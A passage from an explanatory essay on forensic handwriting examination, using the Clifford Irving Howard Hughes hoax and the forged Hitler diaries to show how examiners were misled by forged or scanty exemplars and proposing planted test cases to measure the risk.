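In 1971, the novelist Clifford Irving convinced the publisher McGraw-Hill that the reclusive billionaire Howard Hughes wanted his help with an autobiography. His proof included forged letters from Hughes. McGraw-Hill hired Osborn Associates, a respected New York firm of handwriting examiners. Time's *ECCENTRICS / Rashomon, Starring Howard Hughes* reported that the firm matched the documents to writing from as early as 1936, including a pilot's log from 1938 and a letter from 1970. Paul Osborn called the evidence that one person had written everything "irresistible, unanswerable and overwhelming".

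Hughes then told reporters by telephone that he had never met Irving, who confessed in January 1972. By February, according to Time, the firm had issued a revised report that cast doubt on the documents. *Famous Forgery Case*, a 2011 blog post, says that experts from the US Postal Inspection Service correctly testified to a grand jury that Hughes had not written the documents. They had an advantage over the firm, because Hughes was by then disputing the letters and they had good reason to suspect forgery.

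The exemplars were apparently genuine and plentiful, so this was an ordinary miss of the kind that trials are meant to measure. But the trials described above came decades later, and their rates would have been a poor guide anyway, because Irving obtained a contract worth $750,000, while the forgers in the trials had at most a small reward to gain. Osborn's certainty was no guide either. Examiners in the large handwriting trial, similarly, often thought the comparisons they got wrong were easy.

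### The Hitler diaries

In April 1983, the West German magazine Stern announced that it had found Adolf Hitler's diaries. It had paid 9.3 million marks for 60 volumes, all forged by Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia. A year earlier, Stern's journalists had asked several experts to compare the handwriting on one diary page with that in other documents, without telling them about the diaries. DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* notes that Kujau had also forged some of those other documents.

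One of the experts, the American examiner Ordway Hilton, said there was "just no question" that the same person had written both documents he received. If Kujau wrote both, Hilton was right, but he mistakenly assumed that the writer was Hitler.

A better examiner is more likely to reach the wrong answer when the exemplar is forged. If a forger had written the exemplars in Found and Rogers's trial, the skill that led examiners to accept nearly all the genuine signatures would have led them to accept nearly all of that forger's work.

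Forged exemplars explain only part of the failure. Police examiners who had some genuine Hitler autographs from the Federal Archives also concluded that the papers seemed to be in his handwriting. But they had seen very little of the diaries. The Christian Science Monitor's *New twist swells uproar over alleged Hitler diaries* (1983) reported that, according to the head of the archives, only one of the eight documents his office had pronounced genuine appeared to come from the diaries.

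People who could examine whole volumes soon found that the diaries were forged. Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries* reports that the autograph analyst Kenneth Rendell examined two volumes under a microscope and concluded that they were fakes. It also reports that chemists analysed the paper, covers, bindings, labels and glue of three volumes, and that the man who supervised the work called the diaries "obvious fakes".

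Before that, the quantity of writing had persuaded several experts that the diaries were real. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper at first authenticated them, asking who would forge 60 volumes when six would have been enough. According to Time, a Swiss expert had made the same argument about 30 volumes of forged Mussolini diaries, whose forger confessed that she had spent years perfecting her imitation. But extra writing helps expose a forgery only if someone examines it, and Stern's experts had received a single page.

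Nobody can calculate a miss rate from famous cases like these, because the most successful forgeries have never been exposed. But a laboratory could measure how vulnerable it is to false exemplars by occasionally planting a test case in which the supposedly genuine writing is forged, and counting how often its examiners ask where that writing came from.
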